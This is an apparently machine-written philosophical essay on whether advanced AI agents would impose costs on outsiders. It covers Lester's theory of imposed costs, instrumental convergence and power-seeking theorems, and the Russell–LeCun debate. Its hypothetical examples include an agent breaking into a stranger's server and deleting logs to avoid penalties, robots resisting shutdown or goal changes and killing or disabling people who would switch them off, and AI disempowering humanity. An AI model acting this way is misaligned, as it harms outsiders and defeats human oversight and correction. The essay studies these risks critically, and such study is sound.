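# Would advanced AI impose costs on others unless designed not to? The non-imposition principle of cooperation

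## What counts as imposing a cost on others, and what would a principle against it require?

The non-imposition principle is the rule that an agent should not pursue its goals by imposing costs on others. People have long applied such rules to one another and to companies. The rules are now relevant to artificial intelligence because developers are building language-model agents. These are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, that have tools such as a web browser or a command line and work through a task over many steps. Such an agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set the task. Its work also affects outsiders, people who neither instruct it nor have an agreement with it. The agent may spend their money, tie up their machines or take away their choices.

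Writers disagree about whether capable AI systems would treat outsiders this way by default, meaning without designers deliberately trying to produce or prevent it. Some hold that nearly every goal gives a capable agent reasons to take what belongs to others. Others expect AI systems to be restrained by self-interest, by the human writing they are trained on, or by the laws and markets around them. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters, because nobody could easily stop such a system from taking what others have.

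The phrase "non-imposition principle" has no standard source in research on AI alignment, the effort to build systems that pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The closest match in name is Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, a proposed design rule that an advanced AI and its human operators should never come into conflict. That rule protects operators but not other people. An agent could follow it perfectly, accepting every order to shut down, and still empty a stranger's bank account on its operator's instructions.

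Moral philosophy has several older, related principles, which philosophers often treat as a single "harm principle". *Harm Principles* distinguishes those that say an act is permissible only if some condition holds from those that say an act may be permissible even if the condition fails. Non-imposition is an "only if" principle. Violating it makes an act wrong, at least until someone shows that the cost is of a permitted kind, but an act can comply with it and still be foolish, dishonest or unkind.

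### Loss, baseline and consent

An agent imposes a cost on someone when it makes them worse off, relative to a stated baseline, without their consent. Suppose an AI agent is running a weather simulation for its principal and finds a stranger's idle server with a weak password. A night on the server is worth 10 to the principal, but the owner loses 6 through electricity, wear and a delayed backup. If the agent had asked, the owner would have agreed for a payment of 7.

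The definition requires a loss because people also do each other unasked favours. If the agent had logged in only to fix the weak password, and the owner was glad of it, the agent would have imposed no cost, though it might still have trespassed. The definition mentions consent because people often accept losses in exchange for something better. An owner who rents the machine out for 7 bears the same loss of 6 but has agreed to it. The consent must also be free of force and fraud. If the agent used a false maintenance notice to get the owner to click, it would not have the owner's consent.

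The hard part of defining a cost to others is choosing the baseline against which to measure a loss. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives the most widely accepted comparison, which is between how well off a person is and how well off they would have been had the agent not acted. Making this comparison requires a causal model of what the agent's actions lead to. The paper prefers to use a chosen default action or policy as the baseline. This avoids assuming that inaction is harmless. When an agent already runs a building's heating, for example, doing nothing lets the pipes freeze. Researchers who try to quantify an AI system's side effects must also choose a baseline.

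The definition does not include intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions that act on behalf of people, and conclude that the law should judge them by objective standards of behaviour and make the companies behind them pay for the risks they create. In the example, we can ask who bears the cost of 6 without first settling what the agent meant to do.

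### Four outcomes for one server

Economists call the owner's loss of 6 an externality, an effect of an activity on someone who is not party to it and whose gain or loss the actor does not count. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* states the usual worry that people and companies feel freer to take risks when they do not bear the costs. An agent that counts only its principal's side would break into the server for a gain of 1 as readily as for a gain of 10, although a gain of 1 would leave the principal and the owner 5 worse off in total.

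| What the agent does | Principal | Owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the server alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses it and pays nothing | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Uses it and pays 6 afterwards | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Asks first and pays 7 | +3 | +1 | +4 |

Every use of the machine yields the same total, so a rule based only on totals would treat theft and rental alike. Consent changes who gets the 4 and who decides. Requiring it also prevents waste. If the night were worth only 5 to the principal, no price would suit both sides and the machine would stay idle, as it should. If the night were worth between 6 and 7, the owner would still refuse, even though the use would do more good than harm. Anyone who accepts the non-imposition principle accepts some losses of that sort.

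Now suppose the agent pays the owner 6 the next morning. The owner is back at zero, but the agent still imposed a cost before repairing it, because for some hours the owner bore the loss and the risk of never being repaid. A rule that required only repayment of the loss would also give a calculating agent a reason never to ask, since taking and repaying leaves the principal with 4, while asking leaves at most 3.

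The electricity bill is higher and the backup is late whether or not the owner notices, so an agent does not reduce the cost it imposes by hiding its tracks.

The case is harder if the owner would have lost the night's use of the machine anyway. Suppose a second agent would have seized the machine if the first had not. The owner would still have lost 6 if the first agent had done nothing, so on the simple comparison the first agent harmed nobody. But if the second agent had seized the machine first, it could have used the same excuse. Many copies of one agent scanning the same network could always use this excuse.

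Philosophers repair this by asking what actually caused the loss. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two accounts of harm. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, it harms her if it is a cause of harm to her. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) combines a causal test with a default. It asks whether the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than another, and compares the outcome with a default level of well-being. If the default is that the owner has the use of the machine, the first agent's break-in counts as harm even if another agent would otherwise have broken in. Other facts can still reduce the loss. If the owner meant to scrap the server in the morning, the wear is no loss to them, and the 6 should be lower.

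### Lester's theory of liberty and its critics

Libertarian political philosophers have developed the idea of an imposed cost most fully. J. C. Lester's *Liberty as the absence of imposed cost* (1997) proposes that this absence is what libertarians mean by liberty between people. He later expanded the theory in a book, *Escape from Leviathan*. Lester wanted to avoid a circular definition in libertarian thinking. Libertarians oppose aggression, which they usually explain as the violation of legitimate property, but they explain legitimate property as what people acquire without aggression. An account of liberty that mentions neither property nor rights would avoid this circularity.

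*How Abstract Liberty Relates to Private Property* (Lester, 2022) defines liberty as the absence of "initiated imposed costs". A cost is a setback to the satisfaction of someone's wants, and a want is satisfied when it is in fact fulfilled, whatever the person feels. Failing to help is not a cost. The word "initiated" exempts proportionate defence and redress, but Lester rules out planting landmines in a garden against children who use it as a shortcut. *A Critique of "A Critique of Lester's Account of Liberty"* (Lester, 2022) adds that the word does not imply intention or foresight. This makes the theory unusually easy to apply to machines.

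Preventing a cost to one person can impose a cost on another. If someone's fire sends smoke over a neighbour, banning the fire would leave its owner cold and unable to cook. Lester's rule for such cases is to minimise the overall imposed costs through compromise or compensation suited to the situation. Someone who has already imposed a cost should pay restitution that matches it, multiplied to reflect the chance of getting away with the act. For example, if each intruding agent does damage of 6 and owners catch half of them, each one caught would pay 12, because payments of 6 would cover only half the total damage.

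Lester derives property from this. Before anyone owns anything, a person who controls her own body imposes almost no cost on others, while a stranger who used it against her will would impose a large one on her. Similar reasoning applies to unused things that someone has begun to use. Property is then a rule of thumb for keeping imposed costs low. In *Proactive Imposition*, Lester therefore reads his formula both as a test of costs before any property exists and, for everyday purposes, as a ban on violating property and contracts. He presents all this as a description of liberty and treats its moral worth as a separate matter, whereas the non-imposition principle adds a moral claim.

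Frederick (2013), in *A Critique of Lester's Account of Liberty*, tried to show that Lester's theory destroys the property it was meant to support. In his formal version of the definition, person *y* brings a cost on person *x* if *x* would have preferred the position he would have been in without some feature of *y*, and *y* imposes that cost if *y* initiated it and *x* did not consent. Suppose Alice builds a tree-house on an island and keeps Bob out. Bob would be sitting in it if she had let him, so by this definition Alice has imposed a cost on him. Similarly, an entrepreneur who launches a product creates wants that many people cannot afford to satisfy, and takes income from rivals. Frederick argued that because the entrepreneur could never compensate them all, minimising imposed costs would mean banning innovation, and only a totalitarian state could enforce the ban.

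Lester replied that Frederick had treated every forgone benefit as a cost. Bob is hardly worse off than if the tree-house did not exist, whereas Alice would lose the fruit of her work if he moved in. In the entrepreneur's case, producers do not own their customers' future business, so losing it is the end of a benefit rather than a cost.

Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. Frederick compares Bob's position with a world in which Alice has built the tree-house and lets him in, while Lester compares it with a world in which she never built it. Lester's baseline is better for the tree-house case, because under Frederick's, anyone who makes something good owes it to whoever wants it. The choice of baseline also changes what the agent should do in the server case. Under Lester's, a refusal means the principal misses a gain of 10 but bears no imposed cost. Only the break-in imposes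 a cost, the owner's 6, so the agent must ask permission or stay out. Under Frederick's formula, a refusal costs the principal 10 and a break-in costs the owner 6, so an instruction to minimise imposed costs would favour the break-in.

Lester's position on competition is weaker. The rival producer is worse off than if the newcomer had stayed out of the market, and Lester grants that, before any property rules exist, each rival is an imposed cost to the other. He argues instead that blocking the product would impose more on consumers and producers than allowing it. He similarly concedes that Bob may feel some frustration at being excluded, but answers that Alice would lose far more from an intrusion.

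That answer depends on what human wants happen to be like. Frederick raises the case of a "Monster" who suffers so intensely from other people's innocent activities that minimising costs would mean stopping them. Lester replies that giving way would produce more such monsters, and that his theory has to work in the real world, not in every logically possible one. This is a fair defence for human beings, but a weaker one for artificial agents if their designers can make a goal as strong as they like.

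Richard Garner (2006), a fellow libertarian, raised a different objection in *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty*, arguing that costs and constraints can each occur without the other. A man who hates the colour blue bears a cost when someone walks past in a blue shirt, but nobody has constrained him. If a man sits contentedly in a room while someone secretly locks the door and unlocks it an hour later, he has been constrained at no cost. Lester replied beneath Garner's post that the locked door does carry a cost, since the man might have wanted to leave. He compared it to borrowing the batteries from someone's smoke alarm and returning them before any fire, where the cost is "a risk at your expense". On the shirt, he replied that if the owner of the place allows blue shirts, the visitor accepted that chance by coming in, so nobody has imposed anything.

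The smoke alarm example answers most of the remaining questions about the owner who never notices. Suppose the agent's use of the server consumed no extra power and caused no wear, but there was one chance in a hundred that the owner would need the server that night and lose 600 without it. The expected loss is again 6. The cost would fall to zero only if the agent could vacate the machine instantly and without risk. Philosophers of law discuss a similar puzzle about a man who naps in an absent stranger's bed and leaves no trace. Anyone who thinks he has still done wrong is appealing to the owner's authority over the house. A designer who wants AI agents to stay out of other people's machines even when using them would cost the owners nothing therefore needs a rule against trespass as well as one against imposing costs.

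### Which costs to permit

Read strictly, the principle would forbid opening a bakery across the road from another one. It would also forbid lighting a stove or driving, since driving exposes every pedestrian to some danger. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* makes the same point against the idea that people fully own themselves. It argues that if everyone had equally strong protection against every infringement, including trivial amounts of pollution from others, too many actions would be impermissible.

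A workable principle therefore needs a list of permitted costs. It should include losses from fair competition, the small risks people impose on one another in ordinary life, offence at what others think or do in private, and harm from proportionate defence. Lester's own theory permits some costs of this kind, such as the trivial and reciprocal cost of taking up room in the world. The list usually comes from law and custom, and much of the principle's moral content depends on it. Frederick objects that Lester's argument really relies on familiar ideas about rights. The same objection applies to the non-imposition principle, but it is a reason to state the list openly rather than to drop the principle.

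The list is also harder to apply to AI agents than to people. A nuisance that is trivial from one household may be serious from a million copies of one program. Reciprocity also fails when AI agents expose people to smoke or traffic accidents but can't be harmed by breathing smoke or being hit as pedestrians themselves.

### Benevolence, cooperation and obedience

If the owner's server had broken down, a benevolent agent might use its own resources to repair it. The non-imposition principle does not require this. It demands much less than caring about other people's welfare does, so it may be easier to teach or enforce.

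Cooperating with a partner is also different from not imposing costs on others. The agent and its principal may work together well, share the 10 and leave the owner to bear the cost, much as cartel members cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Evidence that AI agents cooperate well with their partners is therefore not evidence of how they treat outsiders. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that effective cooperation within a population of agents does not necessarily produce reliable collective outcomes.

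Obedience has the same gap, since a perfectly obedient agent would use someone else's server if its principal told it to. Developers usually train for more than obedience. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the common trio of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in which helpfulness should not take priority over harmlessness. But harmlessness there means avoiding offensive or discriminatory output and refusing dangerous tasks. Using an idle server overnight is neither offensive nor obviously dangerous, so an agent could meet both requirements while the owner paid for the server's use.

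### How restraint could arise without design

An agent might reason its way to the non-imposition principle. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that developers who hardwire a written constitution into an AI system will fail to control it, and looks to values that humans and digital agents could share because both are agents. It traces these values to the internal features an agent needs in order to act, and to whether others accept it as an agent. The difficult step is getting from valuing one's own agency to giving weight to someone else's. An agent may want very much to run its own affairs and still see no reason to care whether others can run theirs. David Gauthier's proviso, a rule against bettering oneself by worsening the position of others, is one attempt to justify that step from self-interest.

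Training might also instil restraint that developers did not intend. Language models learn from human writing in which people ask before they borrow, apologise for damage and resent thieves, and some of that may carry over into what an agent does with a stranger's password. But the same writing is full of people who take what they can, so the presence of the norm in the text is only weak evidence that an agent will follow it. *AI Agents and the Law* extrapolates that alignment tuning will make agents resist plans that conflict with that tuning, but this restraint would be a product of design.

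The pressure could also come from outside. An agent that expects owners to detect one intrusion in ten will prefer to pay 7 for the server rather than break in once the penalty exceeds 70. Incentives can also push towards conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that present law would probably trap humans and highly capable AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Defection here means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side. They propose giving AI systems certain legal rights, which would change the law but could leave the AI systems themselves unchanged. But *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* warns that formal rules can give rise to forms of collective organisation that nobody intended.

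These routes would produce different kinds of restraint because they could give an agent different kinds of goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. If its final goal is a finished weather simulation, then computing time and good relations with people who own computers are instrumental goals. Reasoning or training might make respect for owners a final goal, but penalties alone make it instrumental. An agent restrained only by penalties pays the owner 7 as long as the owner can read the server's logs, but has no reason to pay once the agent can delete them.

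## Why might an agent with a harmless goal harm other people?

The agent that needs a weather simulation would use someone else's server without paying if the server was useful and it had no reason to leave it alone, even if it didn't dislike the owner. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI system would be in this position unless its designers took care to prevent it. Researchers have since developed more precise versions of his argument, and they still disagree about how much it proves.

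### The chess robot

Omohundro's example is a robot that values only winning as many chess games as possible against good opponents. His argument does not depend on whether the robot uses neural networks, a theorem prover or something else, because he counts any system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, begins with self-improvement. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to rewrite its own software. It also has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without ending up anywhere better. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that avoids every loss of this kind acts as if it maximised expected utility. That means giving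 each outcome a number, weighting the numbers by probability and picking the action with the highest average.

Under that rule, a chess robot has a reason to protect itself. Suppose it wins 100 games a day and could run for another 1,000 days. If someone unplugs it tonight, it loses 100,000 wins, but it would give up only 100 by spending a day making itself harder to unplug. The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that if the roboticist is likely to keep trying to unplug the robot, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

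The same rule gives the robot a reason to acquire resources. It needs computing power to search for moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would both help it win. It also has a reason to hurry, because resources it gets earlier are useful for longer, and somebody else might take them first. When others already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to obtain them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Some of the robot's other drives, such as the drive to waste less electricity, harm nobody.

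Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He does not claim that robots feel urges or that harm is inevitable. He recommends giving AI systems cooperative goals and backing this up with laws, much as societies restrain human sociopaths. Whether this kind of harm can occur without anyone intending it is a separate dispute.

Omohundro's claim is about AI systems powerful enough to foresee the effects of their actions in the wider world. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, reads him as describing the kind of AI systems that already exist. On that reading he would be wrong about ordinary chess programs, which search only through chess moves and so cannot consider hiding a plug or robbing a bank. A language-model agent is closer than a chess program to the systems Omohundro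 describes, because it handles passwords, invoices and shutdown commands in its ordinary work.

### An agent with no interest in its neighbours

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping its present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we cannot assume that a very intelligent agent would care about the people whose resources it could use.

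Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled the part of this argument about resources mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources allocated there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total value.

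An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of the region has the same value to it, so anything it does there is only a means to something elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it never reduces the agent's stock of resources and at some point adds to it. The agent may need some resources to start, as it would to build solar panels. If it needs none, the plan is a "free lunch". Both terms are defined only by the agent's own resources, so using a stranger's idle server could be a free lunch even though the owner pays for the electricity.

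Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch, and can carry it out with resources that its best plan leaves unused. Then at least one of its best plans includes taking something from the region, though a plan that leaves the region alone may be equally good. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every one of its best plans involves taking. This is true even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the region's state could make to the agent.

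Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its own region is 0, 0, 0 and somebody else lives in a neighbouring region of three bits. Using only its own region, the agent can score 1 by burning one bit to turn another into a 1. By burning all three of the neighbour's bits, it can turn its own region into 1, 1, 1 and score 3. It would therefore burn them even if it placed some value on leaving the neighbour's region intact, as long as that value was less than 2.

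The neighbour is not safe either if the agent cares a lot about the region but wants something different there. An agent that also values 1s in the neighbour's region will set the bits there to 1 or burn them, leaving at most one 0, so a neighbour who liked the pattern 0, 1, 0 loses it.

The agent has no reason to take resources once it has no use for more. If its own region already read 1, 1, 1, it would neither gain nor lose anything by burning the neighbour's bits. But an agent trying to win as many chess games as possible can always use more resources. The thesis is therefore more convincing for open-ended goals than for a task like running one simulation by Tuesday, where an agent with enough computing power of its own gains little from more.

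Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth's energy would still be valuable to a superintelligence, contrary to the view that it would ignore Earth because space has so much more. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the agent would take that too unless collecting it used more resources than it yielded. The argument holds within their model, but the model assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. The model also represents other agents only through the agent's predictions of what will happen in each region, so the chance that an owner would change the locks or retaliate has to be included as a reduction in what the agent expects to gain by acting there.

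### Counting goals

The model follows one agent with a given set of values. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked instead how many possible goals would make it useful to gain power. They used Markov decision processes, a standard way to model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each one. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that maximises total reward.

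Suppose an agent can either go to room A and stay there forever, or go to a hub that leads to rooms B, C and D and stay forever in one of those. We do not know its goal, so we draw the reward for each room independently from the same continuous distribution. If the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, it goes to the room with the highest reward. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes to the hub in three quarters of the draws. If room A stands for shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown under three quarters of these goals. With 99 rooms beyond the hub, the share rises to 99 per cent.

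An impatient agent has less reason to prefer the hub. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, and let each reward be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. On a scale where staying in room A is worth A's reward, going to the hub is worth (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best reward among B, C and D. A single reward averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4, so going to the hub is worth 1/2 + γ/4 on average. This is also the probability that going to the hub beats staying in A, because A's reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) prefers the hub in 50 per cent of draws, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers it in 72.5 per cent.

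Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the best it could do from there onwards, averaged over possible reward functions and rescaled so that it does not grow without limit for patient agents. In the example, power is 1/2 in room A and 3/4 at the hub. Their theorems do not require rewards to be independent. If any four different rewards are assigned to the four rooms in every possible way, the highest reward is beyond the hub in 18 of the 24 assignments. The theorems compare reassignments of this kind, and they apply whenever the possibilities that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of those that follow the other.

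In Pac-Man, for example, the game stays on a single final screen once a ghost catches the player, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of different situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's real score.

Keeping options open does not always harm others. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. For most goals, it would be better not to smash the vase straight away, because smashing it would rule out every future in which it is intact. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why this kind of power-seeking disempowers others.

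### From wanting resources to imposing costs

In the example, nobody owns the hub, and the agent harms no one by going there. The argument needs three more premises to show that an agent that wants resources will harm others. First, somebody else must hold the resources or need them. Second, taking them must serve the agent better than buying them or going without. Third, the agent must give the owner's loss too little weight to outweigh the advantage of taking them.

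The server example shows how the premises combine. The principal gains 10 from using the server, the owner loses 6 if it is taken, and the rental price is 7. Let *c* be the burden on the principal, in effort and expected penalties, of taking the server. Let *w* be the weight the agent gives to the owner's loss, where 1 means that it counts as much as an equal loss to the principal. The agent prefers taking the server to renting it when *c* + 6*w* is less than 7, and to going without it when *c* + 6*w* is less than 10.

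An indifferent agent, with *w* equal to 0, will break in whenever doing so costs less than 7. If the cost of breaking in is 1, the agent will break in at any weight below 1. If the owner refuses to rent out the server, the agent stays out only if the weight is at least 1.5. So an agent that cared equally about the owner and its principal would still break in after a refusal. Concern for other people's welfare is therefore not enough to make an agent follow the non-imposition principle.

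Each premise can fail. An agent might find better algorithms or unclaimed sunlight instead of using what others have. Locks and courts can make taking things a worse option than buying them, although how far this holds depends on how powerful the agent is. Designers can also try to give the agent some concern for the people it affects.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a little of this concern could prevent the worst outcome. They point out that a nation-state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, because it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. Such concern protects better against catastrophes than against ordinary losses. Even a small weight counts heavily against extinction because the loss is so large. With a weight of 0.1, however, the server owner's loss counts as only 0.6, and the break-in is still well worth it to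 the agent. An agent could therefore be unlikely to cause extinction and still steal routinely.

### Is power useful for most goals?

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence holds even as a claim about what would help an agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to test this claim for agents with randomly selected desires. He found that such agents tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more options later. He found no such tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe only weakly at best.

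If an agent's desires were completely random, the usefulness of resources might not decide what it does, even though money appears to be useful for nearly everything. Random desires cover every feature of an outcome, including how the agent got there. Some agents would value having stolen a server for its own sake, others would value not having stolen one, and these preferences can outweigh the server's usefulness. But people give AI agents goals that cover much less. A request for a weather simulation, for example, covers the simulation but not how the agent gets its servers. The less a goal covers, the more the usefulness of resources decides what the agent does.

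Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for something to "promote" a goal. One answer is that it makes success more probable than some alternative would. Using the stranger's server makes the simulation more likely to finish on time than doing nothing. But if the agent could rent an equally good machine instead, using the server makes no difference. This is the problem of choosing a baseline again, applied to the agent's gains instead of the owner's losses.

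Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to defend what is right in the thesis that power is instrumentally convergent. He agreed with its critics that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof, so he set out to provide one. In his framework, an agent's choices lead to final outcomes with various probabilities. Each assignment of probabilities to outcomes is called a lottery, and an agent has more power when a wider range of lotteries is available to it. Tarsney considered an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no pattern of values is impossible, and it almost certainly cares about something.

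The strength of the result depends on what "wider" means. If one choice offers every lottery that another offers and some more, the random agent is more likely to take it than the other. If the choice extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so.

Survival is a good example of this. An agent that is destroyed can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survives, it could usually produce that same lottery by doing nothing, and it could choose others as well.

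The result is weaker if the wider range includes the narrower one only in relabelled form. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. Going up leads to them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down seems to give more power, since it offers the upward lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, plus another lottery. But the third outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does, so only the first two matter. Agents that prefer the first go up, and agents that prefer the second go down. Random agents therefore divide equally, because the extra lottery appeals only to those that would have gone down anyway.

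Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that even simple results are informative, such as the result that agents would make sacrifices or take risks for certain kinds of power. He admits, though, that real choices almost always close off some possibilities while opening others. Breaking into the server gives the agent a night of computing but may mean that the owner never rents to it again. Tarsney proves that no instrumentally convergent notion of power can rank every pair of options like these, so we often cannot predict which an agent will choose without knowing its goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent in that position would give up few possibilities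 by offending an owner. The thesis therefore supports worries about superintelligence better than it supports predictions about agents that still depend on the people around them.

Critics have also disputed Omohundro's claim about keeping one's present goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If this is correct, the chess robot is not irrational if it lets someone make it value checkers. But it might resist the change without being rationally required to, and Gallow's results suggest a tendency to do so. This dispute matters more to operators who want to correct an agent than to outsiders, because a robot that might later care about checkers still has a reason to take the server for chess now.

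### From what would help to what an agent does

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power may be useful for many goals, but disputes Bostrom's inference that many agents would pursue certain things because those things would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

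He adds that predictions of catastrophe need an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), whose argument Thorstad uses as his model, is more cautious about how many systems would seek power, suggesting that some AI systems with problematic objectives may do so by default.

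The claim that AI agents would impose costs on others is stronger than the claim that they would pursue resources, but weaker than the claim that they would try to control the world. Most people pursue money, few rob banks and almost nobody tries to control the world. An agent that breaks into servers is like a bank robber, so Thorstad's doubts about world domination do not settle whether such agents would be common. His reason for not robbing banks is more relevant. He is saying, in effect, that he gives great weight to other people's losses, and it is an open question whether an AI agent would do the same.

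Thorstad then turns to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. In the example with the hub, three quarters of the ways of assigning rewards favour the hub, but an agent acts only on the rewards it has. If its designers gave room A the highest reward, it goes to room A, however many other assignments favour the hub. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may find it hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The question is then how accurately designers can choose among goals, and counting how many goals favour power doesn't answer it.

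Thorstad also objects that the count depends on how we describe the environment. If we replace room A with "Dreamland", a sealed network of ten connected rooms where the agent can only count sheep, then by the same reasoning 10 of every 13 draws favour Dreamland over the hub. If that prediction is sound, designers could make power-seeking agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If it fails because a sensible agent would value all ten rooms alike, then the number of rooms behind a door is not good evidence about which door the agent would choose.

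This is a strong objection to counting, but it does not affect Tarsney's more demanding results. Dreamland offers new outcomes but does not let the agent bring about everything it could outside. It contains a relabelled copy of the outside world's possibilities, and for such cases Tarsney found only the weakest form of convergence. His stronger results apply to money and computing power only to the extent that these really let the agent bring about everything it could without them, and more.

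Thorstad also argues that the theorems establish the wrong claim. They suggest that agents would avoid shutdown, which would explain why a dangerous agent is hard to stop but not why it would be dangerous. His earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five challenges to the leading theorems, while the later paper raised three.

That leaves the informal argument that AI agents become dangerous because they are misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment is often harmless, as in an agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that achieving it outweighed all other concerns. Similarly, the agent in the server example can break in because it gives little weight to the owner's loss, or because it values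 a night's use at thousands instead of 10.

Thorstad doubts that language models would go wrong so badly, because they understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old picture of an AI system that follows its instructions literally and understands nothing else. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a task, because a model can answer a moral question well when asked and still fail to raise it while looking for spare computing power. Giving everyone cancer is also an obvious atrocity. An agent that refused to do that could still use a stranger's idle server overnight and see no reason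 to pay the owner, because the wrong is small and easy to excuse.

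## Must someone intend an AI system to be harmful or cooperative?

Omohundro's drives would arise without anyone building them in. Critics reply that machines will have only the goals people give them. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear power-hungry AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Human reasoning, he argued, comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it was produced by natural selection, a competitive process. A machine with a different history need not share those goals. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, made the same argument in Scientific American that year, using the example of orangutans, which are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. Zador and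 LeCun concluded that an AI system's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot that earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off, the robot earns 0.99 on average by leaving the person alone and 1 by pressing the button. Its best policy is therefore to press the button, although nobody gave it a wish to survive or to dominate anyone.

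LeCun didn't dispute the arithmetic, but he doubted that anyone would build such a robot. He said a sensible designer would add a term to the objective that penalised harming people. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 would be enough. If the term failed, people could correct the objective or build a specialised machine to stop the robot. LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect such cars. Zador added that killing people invites retaliation, so it would rarely be the best plan for a robot that was not omnipotent. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many such safeguards to list one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI systems before they have got them right.

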